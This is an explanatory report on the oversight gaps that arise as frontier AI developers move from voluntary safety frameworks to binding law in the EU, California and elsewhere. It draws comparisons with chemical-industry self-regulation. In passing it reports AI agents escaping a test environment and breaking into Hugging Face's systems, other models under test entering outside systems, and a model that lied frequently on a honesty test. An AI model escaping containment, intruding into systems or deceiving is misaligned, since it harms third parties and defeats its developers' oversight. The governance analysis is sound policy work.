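# Accountability gaps between voluntary and mandatory AI oversight

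## What is an accountability gap between voluntary and mandatory oversight?

An accountability gap is a period when no one outside a company can learn of a dangerous practice, judge it and impose consequences for it. A gap can open when an industry moves from voluntary safety rules to mandatory ones. This can happen if a company weakens or drops a safety promise before the law meant to replace it takes effect, or before any authority has the power to investigate and punish violations of that law.

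The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now moving from voluntary to mandatory oversight. The worry is that incidents, meaning events in which a product or activity causes harm or escapes the limits on it, cluster in the period after companies loosen their voluntary commitments and before enforceable law takes effect. Other industries have gone through the same period, and their records are the best available evidence on whether firms became more dangerous during it and which temporary arrangements kept them accountable.

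### Promises, laws and accountability

Self-regulation means safety rules that a firm or industry sets for itself and can change without anyone's permission. In AI, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), the participating companies set the standards, and enforcement rests on reputation, contracts and pressure from other firms. A binding rule is a legal duty that a firm cannot rewrite or withdraw from. A court or public authority can enforce it, though not always immediately.

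Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a company, and a forum, such as a court, an agency or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question and judge the explanation, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition fits private firms equally well. Transparency alone does not meet it, because a company can publish a document that no one in particular has the job of examining. A firm can be accountable without being punished, as long as someone could punish it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, make the same distinction for AI companies, treating a firm as answerable if it has a written record of who made which decisions, but as accountable only if its explanation can lead to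 a correction, a remedy or a sanction.

Bovens also counts informal consequences, including damage to a public image. A firm can suffer such damage only for what the public knows about, and under self-regulation the firm largely decides what that is. The risk to its image can therefore narrow an accountability gap but does not necessarily close it, so gaps are often a matter of degree.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

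A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California law applies the term to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The law counts a developer as "large" if its group's revenue exceeded $500 million the year before.

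Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published statement of which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework names a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It then describes how the company will test whether a model has reached the threshold, and what safeguards it will put in place if the model has. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and all twelve included a provision for updating the document.

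That last provision leaves companies to regulate themselves. A company needs to be able to revise its framework as it learns, but the same freedom lets it weaken or withdraw a safety commitment it made publicly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the changes it traced weakened or removed a commitment. That figure may be too high, because Zhu's rules count a change that both tightens and loosens a commitment as a weakening, and no second person coded the texts independently. Zhu also found that the developers' own accounts of their revisions left out 30% of the material changes, so outsiders may not notice right away when a commitment is weakened or withdrawn.

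### The four functions of oversight

Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* takes from the regulation scholars Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin the idea that any system of control has three parts: a standard, a way to monitor conduct against it, and a way to correct conduct that falls short. For safety oversight, it helps to divide monitoring into reporting by the firm and verification of what it reports, which makes four functions.

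- Getting information: someone outside the firm learns what it is doing and what has gone wrong, through incident reports, published test results or whistleblowers.
- Setting a standard: someone decides which conduct is acceptable, whether the firm in its own framework or a legislature in a statute.
- Checking independently: someone whom the firm does not control examines its products, records or premises.
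- Imposing consequences: someone can make the firm pay or change course, by a fine, an order to withdraw a product or the loss of a contract.

One body rarely holds all four functions. Scott observes that in most wealthy countries, legislatures write the rules, agencies and private bodies do the monitoring, and courts keep the formal power to punish. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a looser version of this division in frontier AI, where companies build and decide while outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Divided functions can still provide accountability if they are connected. Bovens points out, for example, that an ombudsman without the power to fine may report to a parliament that can compel a minister to act.

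In a 2026 case, the public got information and some independent checking of the facts, but no judgement on the company's conduct. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI later gave a group of outside investigators limited access. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew and when.

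The functions also depend on one another, though not equally. Information is of some use by itself because customers and journalists can act on it, but a regulator can hardly use a power to fine if it never learns of breaches. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), argues that more information flow and better evaluations will make AI law easier for regulators to enforce.

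Accountability requires an outsider who can learn what a developer is doing, judge it and impose consequences, so it fails if any one of these functions is missing. A gap opens when the first function lapses and closes only when all three are working again, which can be much later.

### The dates in a transition

Lawyers distinguish several dates that people loosely describe as a law "coming in". Adoption is the day the legislature passes the law. In the European Union, a regulation then enters into force, usually on the twentieth day after publication. EASA explains to the aviation industry in *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* that the rules then exist and have legal effects but are not necessarily mandatory. They become mandatory for firms on the application date. The enforcement date is the day an authority can begin to investigate and punish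 breaches, and the time between application and enforcement is the grace period.

Northmoor is an invented firm that trains large AI models. In January of year 1, it publishes a safety framework promising that an outside laboratory will test every new model and publish the findings. In March of year 2, while a competitor is ahead, Northmoor drops the promise and ends the laboratory's contract. That June, parliament adopts a law requiring developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before offering it to customers, and to report serious incidents involving the models their customers use. Both duties apply from January of year 3, but the regulator cannot inspect or fine developers until January of year 4.

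| Date | Step | Information | Standard | Independent check | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | Pledge | Laboratory's published findings | Northmoor's framework | Outside laboratory | Bad publicity, lost customers |
| March, year 2 | Retreat | Whatever Northmoor chooses to publish | Northmoor's weaker framework | None | Bad publicity, if anyone notices |
| June, year 2 | Adoption | No change | Law on paper; weaker framework in practice | None | No change |
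| January, year 3 | Application | Mandatory incident reports | Binding law | None | Bad publicity, but no fines |
| January, year 4 | Enforcement | Reports, and documents on demand | Binding law | Regulator's inspectors | Fines |

Northmoor goes 22 months without an independent check, though mandatory information arrives ten months after the retreat. The grace period accounts for only twelve of the 22 months, so studying it alone would miss nearly half of the gap.

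Real transitions are less orderly. A firm may retreat from its voluntary commitments only after a law is adopted, or not at all. Some laws have no grace period. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary, notes that California's attorney general could seek penalties as soon as the state's law took effect, while the state's annual public reports on incidents need not begin until January 2027. Other laws take effect in stages. The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended in 2026, sets different starting dates for different parts of the act, including February 2025, August 2026 and December 2027.

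### Three kinds of gap

Suppose Northmoor releases a model without testing it for dangerous abilities, and the model breaks into another company's computers and deletes its files. Outsiders' options for responding depend on when this happens.

In September of year 2, no binding safety rule applies. Northmoor has broken its promise and may owe damages under the general law, but it has breached no duty to test. This is a no-rule gap, and it can persist even after a legislature has acted. New York, for instance, has already enacted definitions of a frontier developer and a reportable incident, but they do not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420*.

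If the accident happened in June of year 3 instead, Northmoor would have broken the law, but the regulator could not yet inspect or fine it. This is an enforcement gap. The European Union deliberately created one. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models had to comply with their obligations from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's own powers began a year later. These include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and requests to withdraw a model from the market. As late as April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) could assert that no institution was able to compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a release, but that stopped being true in Europe when the Commission's powers began in August.

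Suppose the same accident happened in March of year 4, but with a model Northmoor used only in-house. The regulator would have all its powers, but the law covers only models that customers use, so Northmoor need not have tested this one or report what it did. This is a scope gap, and the Hugging Face break-in may be a real example. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the state laws that require reports of "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories require grave, actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test meant to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, though they treat each element as open to dispute.

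The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of gap can be useless against another. An interim measure is a temporary arrangement that keeps some oversight working until authorities can enforce permanent rules. In a no-rule gap, it has to create a duty, perhaps through a contract or an emergency order, because a larger fine has no effect when there is no duty to breach. In an enforcement gap, the duty exists but no one has the power to enforce it yet. Lawmakers can bring the enforcement date forward, or let the authority punish breaches committed during the grace period once its powers begin.

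Neither step closes a scope gap, which requires redrawing the definition. If Northmoor's regulator had received its powers two years earlier, it would still have had no authority over models in internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require some reports before harm occurs, extend them to models that the public cannot use, and let an agency adjust the details by regulation. Because a wider duty costs firms more, their proposal would keep the broad reports light and reserve the demanding disclosures for a narrow class of events. Gaps can also overlap. An accident with an in-house model during the grace period would fall outside both the law's scope and the regulator's powers, so closing one gap would leave the other open.

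### Why a gap need not produce more incidents

An accountability gap removes a restraint on a firm. Accidents increase only if that restraint was changing the firm's behavior, and there are several reasons it might not have been.

Other pressures may continue. Customers can leave, injured parties can sue, and a firm that knows the enforcement date may start to comply early. The Commission reports that during Europe's grace year, before the power to punish took effect, its AI Office received information from developers and discussed compliance with them. It also reports that most of the relevant companies had signed a code of practice and were implementing it. The Commission is describing its own work, and it offers no evidence that the talks prevented an accident.

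The abandoned promise may also have had little effect while it was in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the effect of safety frameworks depends on how far companies implement them, and that no standardised external audits exist to show whether they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that voluntary measures often lack any mechanism for monitoring. If a company never carried out the tests it promised, deleting the promise does not change its conduct. A company can also quietly stop a practice without deleting the promise.

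The number of incidents can rise simply because exposure has grown, meaning there is more risky activity, such as miles driven or models in use. A new reporting duty can also raise the recorded number just as a gap closes. A period with few incidents proves little either, since a dangerous practice can go on for a long time before it hurts anyone.

Blaming an accountability gap for an accident requires showing that working oversight would probably have changed what the firm did. In Northmoor's case, this depends on what the outside laboratory would have found if it had kept its contract. If its tests covered break-ins, Northmoor's retreat in March of year 2 plausibly led to the loss of the other company's files. If the laboratory tested only for help with biological weapons, the accident would have happened anyway, although the gap still existed.

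## How far has frontier AI moved from company promises to binding law?

Frontier developers made their first joint safety promises in 2023, and several companies have since rewritten what they promised. The European Union's rules for their models began to apply in 2025. As of December 2026, the EU and California can punish a developer for breaking safety rules, while the US federal government still relies on promises.

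### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company probe their models for dangerous behavior (known as red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They said they would keep to the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

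*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%, based on the individual scores in the paper (the paper also gives this average as 22.9%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

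A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of action. The company may still have acted, and it may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some high scores also mean little. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies whose models produce no sound or images passed automatically. The researchers also could not tell whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway. Still, 17 months after the first signatures, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

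At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise to maintain and follow a safety framework with risk thresholds, and to apply particular safeguards when a model crossed one. Twenty companies signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such promises "if-then commitments". They are easier to check than a general pledge to take safety seriously, but they can also cost a company far more, since it may have to delay its next product if a model crosses a threshold.

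### What the companies changed

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that had to be in place before a model reached it. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safeguards, according to the policy text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pause also covered deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

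Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It replaced that promise with industry-wide recommendations, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and regular Risk Reports with a procedure for outside review. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

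Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts another reason, given by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He argued that the old policy put Anthropic under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. But his argument is serious, because a company that runs the test and would be harmed by a bad result has a reason to test less rigorously. The argument also supports having someone else run the test, and Anthropic could have made that change while keeping its pause promise.

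The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. In terms of the four functions of oversight, Anthropic gave up a consequence it had promised to impose on itself and offered more information and some independent checking in return. Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as improving transparency and accountability, and they may, but no outsider can use a Risk Report to make Anthropic stop.

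OpenAI's revision attracted less attention. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". In version 2, from April 2025, Zhu found only a clause that left third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with the new version but did not include this one.

Google DeepMind loosened its danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, although its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The framework had described the threshold as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but it now refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". An outsider could at least argue about whether the rate of progress had doubled, whereas the new wording lets the company decide both the baseline and the size of the increase.

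Zhu's counts show how these examples fit into the wider revisions. The column for weakened commitments includes those that a company deleted or moved to another document.

| Revision | New version | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
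| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Some revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened, including Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2, which also added 57 new ones. But these counts give a promise to pause the same weight as a promise to update a list, so a company can strengthen most of its commitments and still drop the one that would have constrained it most.

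In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long urged aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, published its latest AI Safety Index. The reviewers found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, working mostly from public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

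The grades partly reflect the outlook of the reviewers who gave them. Several, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, are well known for warning about advanced AI, and Mistral complained that the index penalizes companies for releasing their models openly. The finding about pause commitments depends less on outlook, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic has publicly explained its change.

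*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without clear justification. It also notes that a company might simplify its public document while tightening its internal process, or do the reverse. Outsiders can seldom tell which has happened.

Companies can also keep a commitment in place while disputing what it requires. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, describes several such disputes. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity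 capability. Critics said the rating required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the dispute before the model was released.

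### The calendar of binding rules

Legislators took the companies' frameworks as their starting point. California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS finds that the US laws enacted since then largely mirror the industry's existing practices of publishing safety frameworks and assessing and reducing risks.

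| Date | Law | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties begin for newly released general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Duties begin, and the attorney general can seek penalties |
| By June 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Lawmakers approve a bill that requires outside evaluation |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | The Commission can investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models |
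| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Definitions of frontier developers and reportable incidents take effect |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as education and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | High-risk duties begin for AI built into regulated products |

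Companies retreated from their voluntary commitments both before and after the first binding duties took effect. OpenAI revised its framework before any of these laws applied. Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its framework, and Anthropic withdrew its pause promise, during Europe's grace period. By the time Anthropic withdrew the promise, it was also subject to SB 53. The dates alone cannot show that weak enforcement encouraged the changes, and Anthropic cited competition as its reason.

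The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, are the most demanding on the list. Providers of the most advanced ones must evaluate their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, ask for a model's withdrawal and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

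By late August the office had not pursued any company for misconduct, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*. Wilson Sonsini expects it to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use formal powers if those fail. The office also has sources of information beyond what companies choose to tell it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for people working with AI providers to report suspected violations, and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model.

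The postponed high-risk duties concern particular uses of AI, and their delay did not affect the dates for general-purpose models. Colorado's AI law, which the governor signed in May 2024, similarly covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, and lawmakers have since postponed its start. Neither the duties nor the Colorado law was designed to test whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon, so delaying them leaves a different gap from the one the companies' frameworks were supposed to cover.

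The state laws on frontier models differ mainly in how much oversight they leave to the developer. California lets a company decide whether to hire an outside evaluator and requires it only to disclose whether it did. Legislators removed an outside evaluation requirement from both California's and New York's bills, while Illinois kept one in its law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadlines depend on severity. The Trump administration opposes this kind of state legislation, and in December 2025 the president ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court.

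### How SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company mostly decides what the framework contains, but once it is public, breaking it is illegal and carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise and the technology changes quickly, so the state lets them choose their methods, collects evidence about how well those methods work and gives public bodies a way to verify their claims. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has similarly argued that lawmakers should not try to write the best safety practices into statute.

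The weakness is that the company can change the rule it has to follow without anyone's approval. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking the promises in their frameworks but lets them withdraw those promises openly. Suppose Northmoor, the invented developer from the earlier example, had promised in its framework that an outside laboratory would test every new model. If Northmoor released a model without that test, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But Northmoor could instead delete the promise, publish its reasons and release the next model without an outside test. It would have complied with the law throughout, as long as the new framework still covered the subjects the statute lists.

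The framework that legally binds a company in California may also differ from its best-known one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If Gallagher is right, California could never have enforced the pause promise that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. Zhu gives the compliance framework some credit for including a list of changes, which the statute does not require. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them.

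SB 53's main protection against developers weakening their commitments is openness about changes, and so far it has worked poorly. Zhu found that readers could not specifically identify 60% of changes from developers' accounts of three revisions published before the law took effect, and 67% for five published afterwards. These shares include changes that the accounts mentioned only in general terms. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, and not all the companies involved are Californian. But these revisions show that a company can explain at length why it has revised a framework without saying which promises it has changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

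European law gives companies less room to weaken their obligations by rewriting their safety frameworks. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must also maintain a framework. They may revise it, but they must send each update to the AI Office within five business days and explain how and why it changed. More importantly, the AI Act itself requires them to evaluate models and reduce risks, so rewriting a framework does not remove those duties. The AI Office can decide that the revised version is inadequate.

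### The White House accord of September 2026

In a series of incidents in 2026, AI models under test got into outside computer systems, and the US federal government responded with another set of promises. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the same agreement's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

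Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team confirms that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
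- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In some ways this promise is stronger than the one from 2023. It covers models still in training and names the groups responsible for checking. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But fewer companies signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 commitments, are not among the six.

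The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, but Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress has not agreed on any.

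The accord's reporting arrangement is as much of a problem as the missing penalty. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers sends the findings to a regulator or the public. A committee of independent directors may well act on a bad report, which would make the company safer. But if the directors did nothing, regulators and the public wouldn't know there had been a problem.

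### The functions that remain uncovered

The new laws cover the information function best. Developers in the EU and California must publish or submit far more than they did in 2023, and most of the laws protect whistleblowers, although New York's does not. The main gap is in their coverage of models that a company uses only internally.

The United States still depends heavily on standards that each company writes for itself. State laws require developers to have thresholds and safeguards but don't specify where the thresholds should be or how good the safeguards must be. The EU goes further by imposing duties that a company cannot revise, but the AI Office has not yet shown in a contested case what is enough to meet them.

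The largest gap in US oversight is independent checking. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CSIS notes that a presidential order of June 2026 also set up a system for giving the government early access to models. Both arrangements are voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline. Among the states that have acted, only Illinois requires independent checks. In Europe, the AI Office can require developers to give it access.

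Both California and Europe now have penalties, but Europe's can be far larger. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than half an hour's revenue, while a European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $600 million.

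## Does approaching regulation make firms more careful or less?

The prospect of regulation can make a firm more careful or less careful. A firm has reason to take more care if it expects good conduct to prevent a law, soften it or make it cheaper to obey, and less care if it can gain by acting before the law applies. Researchers have found signs of both responses among chemical manufacturers, truck buyers and forest owners.

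### Reasons to take more care

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) treats self-regulation as a way to keep the public out of politics. In its economic model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to press for a law, which would require them to learn about the problem, organize and lobby. If the firms have already cut enough, a stricter law isn't worth that effort. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) similarly models agreements that polluters join because they face the threat of legislation.

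A simplified version of the firm's choice fits in one line. A voluntary safeguard pays for itself if

C < p₀L₀ − p₁L₁

Here C is the cost of the safeguard. Without the safeguard, the chance of a law is p₀ and the law would cost the firm L₀. With it, the chance is p₁ and the law would cost a further L₁. The right-hand side is therefore the firm's expected saving from acting early.

Suppose Northmoor, the fictional AI developer, can pay an outside laboratory $20 million to test its models. Its decision depends on what it expects parliament to do.

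| Situation | Chance of a law without testing | Chance with testing | Cost of the law without testing | Further cost with testing | Expected saving | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law possible but avoidable | 60% | 30% | $100 million | $100 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Threat almost gone | 5% | 0% | $100 million | $100 million | $5 million | No |
| Law certain, testing makes no difference to its cost | 100% | 100% | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing | No |
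| Law certain, testing counts toward compliance | 100% | 100% | $100 million | $75 million | $25 million | Yes |

Firms have reason to try to prevent a law only while its passage is uncertain, a conclusion Maxwell and colleagues also reach. Firms do nothing if lobbying costs consumers too much, because they then have no law to fear. But if lobbying costs consumers very little, a law may be so hard to prevent that firms stop trying.

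A law that is certain to pass can still encourage firms to be careful because they prepare for it, as in the last row. But preparation gives them a reason to keep only the safeguards that the law will require or that help them comply in some other way. If parliament had decided against mandatory outside testing, Northmoor could drop the laboratory and be no less ready for the law.

Firms also have other motives. Innes and Sam (2008) list several that researchers have proposed for voluntary pollution cuts, including fewer inspections, protection from future lawsuits and the chance to encourage stricter standards that raise rivals' costs. A company that already pays for expensive tests may want a law that makes its competitors pay for them too.

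Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release US law did not limit. Companies had to start reporting their releases in 1987, and by 1992 the total had fallen by 40%. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and the researchers used higher membership as a sign that regulation was more likely.

That is indirect evidence that companies respond to the threat of law. They may instead have disliked the publicity. Nobody had collected figures from before 1987 for comparison. States with many conservationists may also differ from others in ways that the researchers' adjustments for income, population and geography did not capture.

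### Reasons to take less care

A safeguard can reduce a firm's sales as well as add to its expenses. If outside testing delayed Northmoor's models and the firm lost $15 million in sales to a faster rival, the total cost of testing would rise from $20 million to $35 million. Testing would then be unprofitable, even in the first row of the table. A rival that cuts its own safeguards can therefore change what is profitable for other firms.

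Firms also have an incentive to leave testing to others. Suppose Northmoor is one of six similar developers, and each one that pays for testing lowers the chance of a law by five percentage points. If all six pay, the chance falls from 60% to 30%, and each developer spends $20 million to save an expected $30 million. But a developer that stops testing saves $20 million and adds only $5 million to its expected cost from the law, so it comes out $15 million ahead if the other five continue.

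Self-regulation can survive this free-riding. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms acting separately may still adopt a modest safeguard, because each knows its own contribution could decide whether a law passes. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find that some firms have a reason to take part even when others do not, if the alternative is a tax on the whole industry. Maxwell and colleagues would let competitors agree on safeguards, which antitrust law can make difficult.

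A deadline gives firms another reason to take less care. Many laws cover only new products, so a company can avoid the cost of complying by selling or buying the old kind before the law takes effect. Companies have the most reason to rush when they are confident the law will arrive on time, whereas the threat of a law encourages care most when its passage is uncertain.

### Did the chemical industry's promises change anything?

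The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main trade association of the US chemical industry, created the Responsible Care program in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after several disasters, including an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Every member had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but members set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

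In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's releases with those expected for its size and type of production.

Companies that joined started out dirtier than similar companies that did not, and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That is a demanding test, because it can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. The results give no sign that membership helped, and only weak evidence that it made companies worse. King and Lenox measured routine pollution rather than accidents, because accidents are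 too rare to reveal much about a company's performance.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Maxwell and colleagues, who used the same government records of toxic releases. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, and public pressure or the threat of regulation may well have caused some of that. But companies that had signed the industry's promise did no better than those that had not, so a regulator that counted signatures would have learned little about which companies were cleaning up.

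King and Lenox suggest that membership in Responsible Care could even protect a careless company, because outsiders found it harder to tell good members from bad ones. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide had already used the program as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the program's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programs need impartial checks, along with pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation.

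Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies carry out a promise to regulate themselves. They studied US industrial facilities that were already bound by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

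The result about threats complicates the simple inequality. A threatened company may make a promise without doing the work, especially if the promise alone is enough to end the threat. Close monitoring reduces that temptation. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

### Acting before the rule applies

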